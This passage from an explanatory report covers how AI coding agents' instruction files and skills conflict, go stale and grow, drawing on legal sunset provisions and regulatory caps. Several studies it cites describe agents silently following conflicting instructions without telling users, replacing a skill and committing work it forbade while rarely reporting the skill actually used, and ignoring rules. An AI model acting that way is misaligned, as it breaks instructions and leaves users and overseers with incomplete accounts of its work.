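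Stating which rule ranks higher helps, but not reliably. When Laddha and colleagues numbered instructions by priority and told the models to follow the one with the lower number, the smallest models complied about half the time. The best model complied in 98.5 percent of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in only 87 percent of all usable replies, because some followed neither. Putting a policy in the system message, where operators normally put policies, did not reliably protect it either. When later lines conflicted with the policy, every Qwen model tested usually followed the later lines, though both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy.

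Users seldom learn that the model had to choose between conflicting instructions. At most 2.9 percent of the replies in that study mentioned a conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count. Closed models from 2024 and 2025 varied more. He et al. found that replies from Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user to a conflict in 45 percent of cases, usually by asking for clarification, whereas GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5 percent of cases with one or two conflicts.

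With skills, the agent may never see the conflict, because it reads only short descriptions before deciding which skill to open. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, estimate that 23.5 percent of the skills installed in public projects are installed alongside another that does the same job. They ran 312 pairs of similar skills in Claude Code. In one pair, a skill for saving progress notes forbade commits. After the researchers added the similar skill, the agent used that one instead and committed the work.

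Across all pairs, adding a similar skill reduced the use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The agents completed just as many tasks, but they met 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements found only in the original skill. The new skill replaced the original in 113 runs, and the final reply named the skill it had used in one of them. Yan and colleagues then added a hook that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the wrong skill. The agent switched to the right one in 96 percent of those cases, but a hook like this works only if somebody has already decided which skill the agent should use.

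### Finding contradictions

Models notice far more conflicts when someone asks them to look. In a test by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 percent. The F1 score combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real. Mason argues that the same agent cannot both detect and resolve a conflict, because it smooths over inconsistencies to get on with its task. The scores suggest a weaker claim, that one model can do both if detection is a separate task.

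According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for files that contradict each other, instructions written for older models, and references to files or commands that no longer exist. It proposes edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. By default it covers instruction files, rules and skills, among other things, but the documented list doesn't include auto memory. The command could therefore miss conflicts between the agent's own notes and the project's rules.

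False alarms are another problem. The model used by dos Santos and colleagues flagged 28 files, but they confirmed conflicting instructions in only 16. One of the 16, from the inkline project, had instructions to put new components in `packages/ui/components` in one section and in `packages/components` in another. Of the 16 files, 81 percent had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 percent of the whole sample. This is roughly what one would expect, since doubling the number of rules about quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

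The planted conflicts in ConInstruct are also easier than some real ones. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes two rules that conflict only on an unusual input. One was that a function should preserve the numeric type it receives, and the other was that invalid input, including "type violations", must cause an error. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were asked for a function that computes octagonal numbers. With only the first rule, both wrote code that returned 29.75 for the input 3.5. With all twelve rules in the set, both wrote code that rejected 3.5 as the wrong type. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the original result, but removing any of the other ten did not.

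When Mitsui asked the models which existing rules conflicted with the rule about numeric types, neither named the right one in five attempts. Running the function on 3.5 revealed the problem immediately. Mitsui proposes storing such an input and its expected result with each decision. Mitsui planned to test whether rerunning every stored input after each new rule would catch such conflicts, but too few arose for a useful comparison. Even rules written to oppose the existing ones changed the outcome in only 3 of 51 cases. However, the tasks were small, independent functions, and rules would have more chances to interfere with each other in a shared codebase.

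In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) also used models' behaviour to search for conflicts, in this case in *model specifications*, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and protecting the user's business. Twelve models answered each request, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

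The researchers then had three of the twelve models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five. Where the five models disagreed strongly, the judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where the five models largely agreed. In some of these cases, principles conflicted. If a request could serve legitimate research or cause harm, refusing it went against the principle "assume best intentions", and answering it went against the safety restrictions.

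Five failures do not prove that the specification contradicts itself, because the models may share a fault from training. The judges agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of the answers, depending on the pair. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to different readings of the specification, which is a reason to check the wording but does not necessarily show that two principles are incompatible. Many of the cases also look like tension between aims rather than strict contradiction. A maintainer could still apply the method to an agent's file by running several agents on unusual cases and reading only the rules that apply where their actions differ.

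### When a useful rule goes out of date

An agent may not notice that a new rule has replaced an old one, though this should be the easiest conflict to resolve because one side is out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits one-line notes from earlier work and can look up the sources of only some of them. A later record has withdrawn one of the claims, but the note looks the same as if the claim still held, and it still cites the original source accurately. The agent discovers the correction only if it uses one of its limited checks on that note.

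*STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios, found that models that recognise a memory as outdated do not necessarily act on the new information, and that questions that assume the old fact is still true easily mislead them. *TEPA* (2026) points out that after a reversal, an agent that keeps every old memory active can do worse than one with no memory at all.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested whether agents revise a rule that used to work. Their agents traded in a simulated market and could update their stored notes or skills after each of five episodes. The market followed one pattern for the first three episodes and a different one for the last two. After the third, fourth and fifth episodes, the researchers tested each agent on a separate episode with the new pattern. They then subtracted any change in the performance of an agent that stored nothing.

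None of the nine methods showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Two episodes of contrary evidence is not much in a noisy market, so agents may still be able to revise rules, but none of these methods did so reliably. A method that writes a rule after a single episode had the largest average gain after both episodes, but it did worse than the agent without stored notes on new episodes where the pattern had not changed. A method that waits for several episodes to agree before it uses a rule scored slightly below zero. These differences could be chance, but waiting for repeated evidence would probably delay correcting an old rule as well as adopting a bad one.

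## Rules that expire

If a rule ends by itself, a maintainer doesn't have to notice that it is out of date. A sunset provision ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A *lapse through disuse* ends a rule that nobody has used for a set time. The sunset date arrives even for a rule that the bookshop's agent follows every day, whereas a rule can lapse through disuse a month after a programmer approved it. (Deleting old notes because a folder is full is a size limit, since a note's survival then depends on what else is in the folder.)

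Laws with end dates are common, and American legislatures have passed them since colonial times. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that they differ from permanent laws only in that they lapse if nobody acts. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years and then let the ban lapse, but it renewed most of the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. A presidential order of April 2025 applies the idea to energy regulations. Existing regulations get an end date one year away and new ones up to five years, according to *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. Agencies may extend the date as often as they like, after inviting public comment on costs and benefits.

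Few courts accept *desuetude*, the legal doctrine that a law can lapse through disuse. Scottish courts can apply it to Acts of Scotland's old parliament, but English courts reject it. West Virginia's highest court accepted it in 1992 for some criminal laws, but only if people had broken the law openly and widely for a long time and the authorities had conspicuously stopped enforcing it. A law that produces no prosecutions because everyone obeys it doesn't meet those conditions.

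The US Supreme Court took the more usual view in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Two laws from the 1870s required restaurants in Washington to serve customers regardless of race, and nobody had enforced them for about 75 years. The Court held that they were still in force. A rule that deleted unused laws would have removed them long before the case. They might even have failed West Virginia's test, because restaurants had broken them openly for decades.

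### The case for end dates

Spelled out, the argument for sunset provisions runs:

1. A rule without an end date stays until someone makes the case against it. With an end date, someone has to make the case for it.
2. When the date arrives, the people deciding have the time and information to judge that case.
3. If the case is weak, they let the rule end.
4. So useless rules disappear and useful ones survive.

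Alexander Hamilton used a version of this argument in 1787 to defend the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. At least every two years, legislators would have to reconsider the army and vote in front of their constituents, which would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen adds that a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since the first. That is most valuable when the first decision was probably wrong, for example because the risk was new, whereas a permanent law is better if the decision was probably right.

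Rules that agents write after a single failure fit the first case well. For example, when the bookshop's ban on upgrading the date library comes up for renewal, somebody can check whether the current version works.

Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, doubt that an end date shifts the burden of proof. They reviewed the literature and the practice of nine countries and the EU for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, and found only limited effects on regulatory burdens. When a rule has an end date, its supporters, such as specialist agencies and interest groups, know they need to defend it. Officials who want fewer rules have no comparable allies. Reviewers also tended to check whether a rule achieved its own goal and to neglect what it cost everyone else. Wegrich and colleagues think sunset provisions could work better if reviewers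 had to consider those costs.

This objection is weaker for agents, because no interest group lobbies for a line in an instruction file. But a model asked to justify renewing a rule can probably think of a plausible reason for almost any rule, much as the maintainers in Wang and colleagues' experiment explained why they needed a guard against illegal castling.

Reviewers may also lack time. Many US states passed general sunset laws in the late 1970s, but enthusiasm soon faded. Agencies had to prepare for the reviews and legislators had to carry them out, yet the reviews achieved little. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes periodic reviews only for economically significant regulations,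 starting with a pilot study. The workload is lighter for an agent's file. If each of the bookshop's sixty rules had a one-year term, a maintainer would review an average of five a month.

### Renewal in bulk

The argument fails if reviewers renew everything. Suppose a maintainer adds $a$ rules a year, each with a term of $T$ years, and renews a share $p$ of the rules that come up, whatever their age. The number of rules then settles at

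$$n = \frac{aT}{1-p}$$

The bookshop added 55 rules in its first year. At that rate, with one-year terms, it would end up with 110 rules if it renewed half of them, and 550 if it renewed nine in ten. If it renewed all of them, the end dates would have no effect on growth.

Tennessee comes close to that last case. Its new administrative rules expire within about a year unless the legislature extends them, which it does for nearly all of them in an annual bill. According to Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, only one rule was not extended from 2005 through 2010.

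End dates may increase the number of rules. Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue that sunset clauses affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises they need to pass a law. Wegrich and colleagues found that governments use them to win approval for controversial bills, including counterterrorism laws. Similarly, a programmer who would reject a doubtful rule might accept it for three months. If renewal is then automatic, the agent's rule file grows faster than it would have without end dates.

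The uncertainty is also a drawback, because people who must follow a rule can't plan around it if they don't know whether it will exist next year. An agent makes no such long-term plans, but the software it writes lasts, so a coding convention that lapses in March leaves the bookshop with code in two styles.

### What comparisons of US states show

Sobel and Dove compared the 50 US states at a single point in time. They recorded which of 15 procedures each state had, including several kinds of review, and estimated how each procedure was related to six measures of regulation. These included enforcement spending, a magazine's ranking of the states and, for 28 states, the number of rules issued each year. States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures, and no other procedure had such a consistent result. A state with only sunset provisions was estimated to issue about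 a quarter fewer new rules per head than a state with none of the procedures.

Three of the six results meet only a lenient standard of statistical significance, and 28 states is a very small sample for separating the effects of 15 procedures. More importantly, a comparison at one point in time cannot show what caused the difference. A state where voters dislike regulation may be more likely both to adopt a sunset provision and to write fewer rules. Tennessee's record also shows that a state can have a strict sunset provision and hardly ever use it to remove a rule. Perhaps agencies issue fewer weak rules when they expect a review, but the study did not test that.

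In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026; first published in 2025) looked at economic output instead. They followed the states from 1963 to the early 2020s using two methods. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in output in states that adopted sunset provisions with the change in states that had not, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. *Synthetic control* compares one state with a weighted mix of others that resembled it before it adopted the provisions.

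Their difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of \$14,000 in output per person, or 59.8 percent. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a US think tank, Quandt instead gives about 27 percent, or \$9,000, within ten years of adoption. Quandt adds that the effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states.

Even 27 percent is implausibly large. It is slightly more than Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto's already high estimate of the gain from holding all federal regulation at its 1980 level, which is a much bigger change than a state law that requires reviews. States that adopted sunset laws probably grew faster for other reasons. Alaska, for example, has a sunset law and also became rich from oil after its pipeline opened in 1977. Counting even part of such a boom as an effect of the sunset law would make the average far too high.

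The synthetic control results are more modest. Tennessee gained about \$3,000 per person, the only robust result among the states. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to evaluate fully. The institute credits Tennessee's success to its strict one-year expiry, but that is hard to reconcile with a legislature that renews almost everything. The starting date is also in doubt, since the institute says Tennessee adopted its provision in 1991 and Sobel and Dove say 1982. They may mean different laws, but a synthetic control needs the right date to separate the periods before and after adoption.

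Quandt and Jones also have an interest in the result. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* urges states to adopt sunset provisions, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies, which makes software for reviewing regulations. That doesn't make the estimates wrong, and the data are public, so others can check the results. For an agent's maintainer, the more serious limitation is that neither study examined whether the rules that lapsed were the useless ones.

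### Idaho's accidental expiry

In 2019, Idaho's legislature did not renew the state's administrative rules in bulk. Under the law at the time, reproduced in Justia's *Expiration of Administrative Rules* (2016), every rule expired on July 1 each year unless the legislature extended it. The legislature normally did so with a single "going-home" bill at the end of its session. One such bill, from the Idaho Legislature (2005), continued every expiring rule for another year.

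The bill failed in April 2019 after the two chambers disagreed about whether both had to approve new rules, according to *Majority of Idaho administrative rules slated to be kept published online* (2019), a report by the local radio station KOZE. All 736 chapters of rules, with 8,278 pages and at least 72,000 restrictions, were now due to expire, although nobody had decided that any particular rule was useless. Governor Brad Little said, "I did not ask for this and did not want this," in *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect* (Office of the Governor of Idaho, 2019).

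Little's administration could keep a rule in force by republishing it as a temporary one before July 1. State agencies reviewed their own chapters, held more than 40 public meetings and told the governor's budget office which rules could go. The office published the proposals for comment, and Little had the final say. Idaho Education News' *Little plans to cut or simplify one third of administrative rules* (2019) gives the plan after four weeks of review:

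| Plan in May 2019 | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Let the whole chapter expire | 139 |
| Let parts of the chapter expire | 79 |
| Rewrite and simplify | 31 |
| Keep unchanged | About 487 |

*Process to Reauthorize Rules Beyond July 1* (Adams, 2019) includes the budget office's list of chapters to keep, among them safety rules for lifts, tests for newborn babies and standards for prunes. *Idaho governor has unfettered chance to cut state rules* (Associated Press, 2019) describes a 1961 rule that the office planned to drop, which required the deputy state veterinarian to wear "neat, clean and correct clothing" on official work. The republished code had 595 chapters, 19 percent fewer than before, according to *Little republishes administrative rules* (Corbin, 2019). The number of chapters cut is a poor measure of how much burden was removed, since a rule like the one on clothing imposed little.

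Expiry led to more careful decisions here than the annual bill had, but conditions were favourable. Agencies were already reviewing their rules because Little had ordered them in January to cut regulations, so some would probably have gone anyway. A complete index listed what was about to expire. When the legislature failed to act, someone else had the power and staff to save the rules worth saving. That also shifted authority away from the legislature, and the Associated Press reported that the Senate majority leader, from the governor's own party, worried that it was abdicating its role.

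Idaho has since given up automatic expiry. A January 2020 executive order set up a five-year review cycle covering a fifth of the rules each year, according to Ballotpedia's *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code (2019-2020)*. In 2023 a legislator proposed a fixed eight-year term for each rule, and the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* (2023) for that bill criticised approving every rule at once each year. The legislature passed a different bill, which replaced automatic expiry with a review every eight years, according to the Idaho Legislative Services Office's *Administrative Rules Overview* (2023). The first cycle began in July 2026. Before each review, the agency must report whether the chapter is still necessary and, if so, why, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Periodic Review of Administrative Rules*. Reviewing all 595 chapters over eight years would mean about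 74 a year.

Those who want a rule removed must now make the case for removing it again, but someone has to write down a reason for keeping it. A maintainer could copy this directly by having the agent check a few rules each week against their recorded reasons and leaving in place any rule that hasn't been checked.

### Expiry without an inventory

Britain planned a mass expiry of laws without a complete list of those it would affect. When the UK left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU laws in force. Under a government bill of September 2022, most of those that were not Acts of Parliament would have expired on 31 December 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. The government's public catalogue listed about 2,400 such laws in mid-2022. Officials kept finding more, and by spring 2023 it listed about 4,800.

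A law that nobody had found would have expired with the rest, without anyone being able to judge whether it mattered. In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the general expiry. She cited the legal uncertainty and said the work had become more about preserving EU laws than reforming them. The final Act listed nearly 600 laws to revoke and left the others in force until someone decided otherwise.

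An agent's instruction set can have the same problem on a smaller scale. The bookshop's rules may be spread over an instruction file, several path-scoped files, skills and auto memory. A program can easily list those files, but it can't reliably separate the rules in a paragraph of prose. If a file expires because nobody has edited it for six months, a vital rule may be lost with it.

### An agent that archives its own skills

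Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, can save a new skill whenever it solves an unfamiliar problem. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a maintenance program that keeps these skills from piling up by archiving unused ones. The program runs if at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. (A later passage in the same documentation gives 30 and 90 days.) Marking and archiving follow fixed rules and don't involve a language model.

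The Curator archives skills but never deletes them automatically. The user can restore an archived skill with one command, and the archive folder stays until the user empties it. An unused skill gets extra protection while it is new because, according to the documentation, zero uses do not prove that a skill is disposable.

Users can also *pin* a skill, which exempts it from archiving and prevents the agent from deleting it, though the agent can still rewrite its contents. The Curator also does not archive any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused. Otherwise, a job that runs once a year would lose its instructions long before it ran.

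A ledger records every change to a skill, when it was made, and whether the user, the agent or the Curator made it. The ledger also keeps the skill's earlier contents, so the user can undo a single change without affecting the rest. It drops its oldest entries when it exceeds 5 MB.

The Curator manages only skills that are marked for it to manage. The agent's background review marks the skills it creates. Skills that a user wrote, or asked the agent to write during a conversation, don't get the mark unless the user hands them over. Nous Research decided against guessing who wrote a skill from its history, because Hermes often edits skills that people wrote, and a guess based on those edits could eventually lead the Curator to archive someone's own work.

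Because of this caution, much of a library may never expire. In the documentation's sample report, the Curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone. A sunset provision has the opposite default, covering every rule unless someone exempts it.

Hermes counts a skill as used when it loads the skill into a conversation, whether or not the skill helps. A vague skill that the agent often opens by mistake therefore stays active, and a precise one for a rare emergency gets archived. Restoring the archived skill is easy only if someone knows it exists, and the agent no longer sees the description that would have reminded it.

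### Deleting skills after five unused attempts

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether removing unused skills improves an agent's work. Agents attempted the same task repeatedly, received a score each time and could write down lessons as skills. Before each attempt, the model chose which skills to read. The tasks were ten machine-learning competitions, with 100 attempts each, and 50 problems in writing fast code for graphics processors, with 50 attempts each. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-sol.

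In one version, the software deleted any skill that the model had not picked for five attempts in a row. Other versions merged similar skills or promoted successful ones to standing rules, which the model saw on every attempt. The table shows average performance compared with an agent that kept all its skills.

| Treatment of skills | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| No skills at all | About −2% |
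| Merge similar skills | +2.2% |
| Promote successful skills to standing rules | +3.0% |
| Delete after five attempts without use | +4.1% |

Deleting skills improved results twice as much as having a library did. It was the best of the three treatments in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. In the competitions, gpt-oss-120b ended with an average of 31 skills with deletion and 312 without it. The smaller library probably helped because the model had less to search through.

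Promotion did worse partly because a standing rule stayed in place after it was no longer useful. In one competition, after 15 attempts, the software promoted advice about LightGBM, a type of model. The agent switched to a neural network at attempt 30, and every later improvement came from that network, but the agent kept receiving the LightGBM advice.

The gains were modest and varied a lot, and the main comparison has no margins of error. For gpt-6-sol in the competitions, deletion raised the score from 93.2 to 94.1, on a scale where 100 is a gold medal. That model picked only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, so at most about three older skills could survive any five attempts, even if more might have been useful later.

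Deleting unused skills was safer in the experiment than it would be in the bookshop, for two reasons. Each task began with an empty library, so every skill was about the current task, and five attempts without using a skill were reasonable evidence that the agent no longer needed it. A bookshop's agent moves between dozens of unrelated jobs and may return to one after a year. The experiment also scored each run by its best attempt, so if deleting a skill caused a crash, the agent lost only one attempt out of 50 or 100. A crash at the bookshop could lose a day's orders.

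### A rule needed once a year

Suppose the bookshop counts its stock every January. While staff move books around, the computer records shelves as empty and orders replacements, so the agent's stock-counting skill begins by pausing automatic orders. One year somebody forgot to pause them, and the shop bought thousands of books it already had.

The Curator would archive this skill around February with the 30-day limit, or around April with the 90-day one. Any limit shorter than a year fails for a job that comes round once a year, unless the user has pinned the skill or tied it to a scheduled job. For emergencies that come at random, no limit is completely safe. If the need arises $r$ times a year on average and a skill lapses after $\tau$ years without use, the chance that it is still there when the agent next needs it is

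$$1 - e^{-r\tau}$$

For something that happens once a year on average, this gives:

| Time without use before a skill lapses | Chance that the skill is still there |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 22% |
| 1 year | 63% |
| 3 years | 95% |

A skill for something that happens once in ten years would need a limit of thirty years to have the same 95 percent chance of being needed before it expires, and a limit that long would remove almost nothing.

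A sunset provision works better if the reviewer knows what the skill is for. With a six-month term, the reviewer in July would find that nobody had used the stock-count skill since January. A recorded reason that mentions the January count and the cost of the mistake would justify renewing it. Without that reason, the reviewer has the same information as the Curator and may repeat its mistake. Bulk renewal would keep the skill, but it would also keep every other skill.

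Keeping such a skill costs very little. Its description takes about 100 tokens, which the model processes forty times in a typical session. Over 1,000 sessions a year, that is four million tokens, which cost \$12 at an assumed price of \$3 per million, while the duplicate books cost thousands. The calculation changes if there are hundreds of such skills, or if their descriptions distract the agent from more relevant ones, but a few exemptions for rare and expensive failures are clearly worth having.

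Pinned skills also accumulate, because nothing removes them. Giving each one an expiry date would solve this without subjecting it to the Curator's 30-day limit on disuse. The bookshop could review its stock-count skill every February, when someone still remembers whether it worked. Only lessons that the agent could easily relearn would then lapse through disuse.

### A rule that prevents its own trigger

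Some rules look unused because they work. In 2019, Idaho's list of chapters to keep included immunisation requirements for schoolchildren. Measles was rare in the state, partly because most children were immune, so an official who judged the rule by the number of recent cases might have concluded that it was unnecessary.

The bookshop has the same difficulty with a rule against testing the payment system with real customers' cards. If the agent always obeys, no customer ever complains about a mysterious charge. The same would be true if the agent had no inclination to use real cards in the first place. A clean record is about equally likely in either case:

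$$\frac{P(\text{no failures} \mid \text{rule prevents them})}{P(\text{no failures} \mid \text{rule is unnecessary})} \approx 1$$

If the ratio is 1, the record supports both explanations equally, however many years it covers. The reviewer has to find out whether the danger still exists, which for the payment rule means checking whether the agent can still reach real card details during a test.

If rules expire through disuse, whether a rule survives depends on where it is stored. In the instruction file, the payment rule is loaded into every session, which counts as constant use under the Curator's definition. In a skill about payment mistakes, the same rule would be removed after a month if the agent never opened the skill, which might well happen. A hook that blocks forbidden actions could count the attempts it stops, which is better evidence that the rule is needed. But a count of zero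 could mean either that the rule is unnecessary or that the agent has read it and is following it.

West Virginia's version of desuetude suggests that a better signal is whether people break the rule openly and nothing happens. Models don't follow every instruction, so an agent's session records will include cases where it ignored a rule. If those cases went well, they are some evidence against the rule, whereas sessions in which the agent obeyed it are not. This evidence is weak when the danger is rare. If breaking a rule causes harm one time in fifty, ten violations in a row still have an 82 percent chance of doing no damage.

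## Limits on the size of the rule set

An end date applies to one rule, whatever else is in the file. A *cap* applies to the rule set as a whole. It is either a limit on the set's size or a duty to remove rules when adding one, and it takes three forms:

- A *fixed ceiling* limits the total, for example to sixty rules or 200 lines.
- An *exchange rule* requires the maintainer to remove one or more rules for each one added.
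- A *budget* limits the estimated cost of all the rules, or the cost that new ones may add.

A ceiling has no effect until the file is full. The maintainer must then decide whether a new rule is more useful than the least useful old one, which is easier than deciding whether an old rule is useless. An exchange rule forces that decision at every addition, even in a short file where every rule is needed. Under a budget, the maintainer compares how much of the budget each rule uses, so removing one rule that uses a lot can make room for several that use little.

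No cap of any kind depends on the minimum cover, so each can be too strict or too loose. A ceiling of 200 rules would make the payments company with 300 necessary rules delete 100 of them, while the bookshop, which needs 25, could keep 175 surplus rules. For an exchange rule, suppose that every new rule is necessary and that the maintainer always removes surplus ones. If the file's bloat is $b$ and each addition requires $k$ removals, the number of additions before necessary rules have to go is

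$$\frac{b}{k}$$

The bookshop has 35 surplus rules, so it could add 35 necessary rules if it removed one surplus rule for each addition, 17 if it removed two, and only three if it removed ten. An exchange ratio above one is therefore suitable for a clean-up but not as a permanent policy.

### What to count

A maintainer who wants to meet a limit with little effort will look for changes that lower the count without removing anything that matters. Those changes depend on the unit used to measure the rule set.

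| Unit | An easy way to lower the count |
|---|---|
| Rules | Join several rules into one |
| Lines | Write longer lines |
| Words | Replace precise wording with vague wording |
| Restrictions, such as "must" | Write "is expected to" instead |
| Requirements | Delete those that no longer apply to anyone |
| Estimated burden | Overestimate what the deleted rules cost |

The unit of the limit also determines which improvements count. For example, attaching the bookshop's rule 37 to the file of shipping rates reduces the reading it requires from 4,800 tokens per session to at most 240. Nearly all of this reduction would count under a budget in tokens per session, but none of it would count under a ceiling on the number of rules.

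### Canada's two methods

*Regulatory Review Commission + Regulatory Budget = A Diet for Better, More Effective Regulations* (McLaughlin and Richards, 2019) reports that the government of British Columbia set out in 2001 to cut its "regulatory requirements" by a third. A requirement was any step people had to take, or any information they had to provide, to get a public service, run a business or exercise a legal privilege. The count covered statutes, policies and forms as well as regulations, so officials could not lower it by moving a requirement from a regulation to a form. The province made the reduction and then switched to a one-for-one rule, removing one requirement for each one added, to hold the new level.

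McLaughlin and Richards attribute the programme's success partly to this clear and comprehensive unit. They also argue that a government needs both a large initial cut to remove the existing surplus and a limit on later growth to make the cut last. Their claim that the programme helped turn Canada's slowest-growing provincial economy into one of its fastest is weaker, since many other things affect a province's growth. It is also impossible to tell from a falling total whether the requirements removed were surplus.

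Canada's federal one-for-one rule, which Parliament put into law in the Red Tape Reduction Act of 2015, combines a budget with an exchange. When a regulation gives businesses more paperwork, the government must cut paperwork of equal cost elsewhere. If the regulation is new rather than an amendment, the government must also repeal an existing one. The budget covers only what businesses do to show that they comply. If a regulation requires a factory to install a filter and report on it every year, the government has to offset the cost of the reports but not the cost of the filter. This makes a new safety standard less likely to displace an old one, but it leaves much of the cost of regulation outside the limit.

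### Two for one and ten for one

In 2017 President Trump ordered US agencies to identify two regulations to eliminate for each new one. The order applied only to new regulations that the government classed as "significant", about 8 percent of new rules according to McLaughlin and Richards. Agencies also could not repeal regulations that a statute required. According to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2018 was the only calendar year of Trump's first term in which agencies reported an overall reduction in costs. President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

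Trump's second-term order, in 2025, raised the ratio to ten for one and told agencies to bring the total cost of new regulations well below zero. The latest official results cover the first eight months and come from *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, a report by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. The report gives a headline ratio of 129 to one, based on 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, and puts the savings at \$211.8 billion.

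The two sides of that ratio use different criteria. A new regulation counts only if it is significant and has a cost, while a deregulatory action counts if it saves anything. OIRA defends the broad definition as encouraging agencies to remove small burdens as well as large ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the \$211.8 Billion* (2026) concludes that OIRA gamed its method to get a higher ratio. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and counting only those gives a ratio of 43 to one. The other 428 dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which can impose real burdens but which every new administration reverses. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted economically significant rules on both sides and found a ratio of about two to one for 2026.

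Many of the deleted texts no longer affected anyone. The Department of Agriculture took credit for removing tobacco rules from programmes that Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier. The Treasury claimed \$128.6 billion of the savings, or 61 percent, without changing any regulation through formal rulemaking. Its list consists mainly of tax notices and declarations that old rulings are obsolete, including guidance on a provision that Congress repealed in 2013. The Department of Homeland Security claimed \$47.7 billion, and its list includes the end of a chemical security programme whose legal authority had expired in July 2023. The GW Regulatory Studies Center asks how deleting guidance can save so much if nobody was spending money to follow it.

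The official table also shows that the number of actions is a poor measure of cost. Of the 646 actions, 108 came from agencies whose total savings rounded to zero in millions of dollars. By contrast, when the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes, passengers saved about \$12.4 billion a year in 1993 dollars, according to a study cited in *Regulatory Reform* (Dudley and Ellig, 2024).

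The ten-for-one order may have done more to discourage new rules than to remove old ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Part of that decline is the usual drop in an administration's first year, though 43 is still fewer than the 54 and 70 issued in the first years of the Obama and Biden administrations. Agencies issued only 23 in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, so a president who wants fewer rules may not need such an order. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), a review of the year's regulation, also concluded that the budget had largely held down new costs, but two actions accounted for most of the savings it recorded.

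By mid-2026 the White House was emphasizing the ratio less, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* promised each agency a cost budget for the following fiscal year. If the target were set in advance, an agency would find it harder to meet it by declaring old documents obsolete.

An agent under an exchange rule would probably also delete obsolete rules first, but in its case the deletions would be useful. A company can ignore a tobacco rule for a programme that no longer exists, but a model processes every line of its instruction file in every session.

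### File size limits

Coding agents limit the size of files rather than the number of rules. The limits differ most in how agents handle text that exceeds them. The table adds to the figures given earlier.

| Text | Limit | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session | 200 lines, as advice | It loads, and the user sees a warning |
| Claude Code's index of its own notes | 200 lines or 25 KB | It doesn't load next time, and the agent gets an error message when it writes too much |
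| Path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 40,000 characters per file, or more with a larger context window | The agent gets the start of the file and a note telling it to read the rest |
| AGENTS.md files in Codex | 32 KiB in total, unless the user changes it | It doesn't load |

Claude Code limits both the number of lines in its index and the index's total size, so the agent can't get around the line limit by writing very long lines. An index that uses all 200 lines has room for an average of only about 125 characters per line. The advice for CLAUDE.md includes no limit on total size.

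Codex loads instruction files from the top of the project down, so the most specific instructions come last, and Codex cuts them first when the total is too large. OpenAI explains that later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. Suppose the bookshop's main file takes up 30 KiB and the payments folder has its own 6 KiB file, which ends with the ban on testing with real customers' cards. Together they exceed the limit by 4 KiB, so Codex cuts the ban. Vaughan writes in the blog post *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* that Codex gives no warning when this happens, and cites two users' reports.

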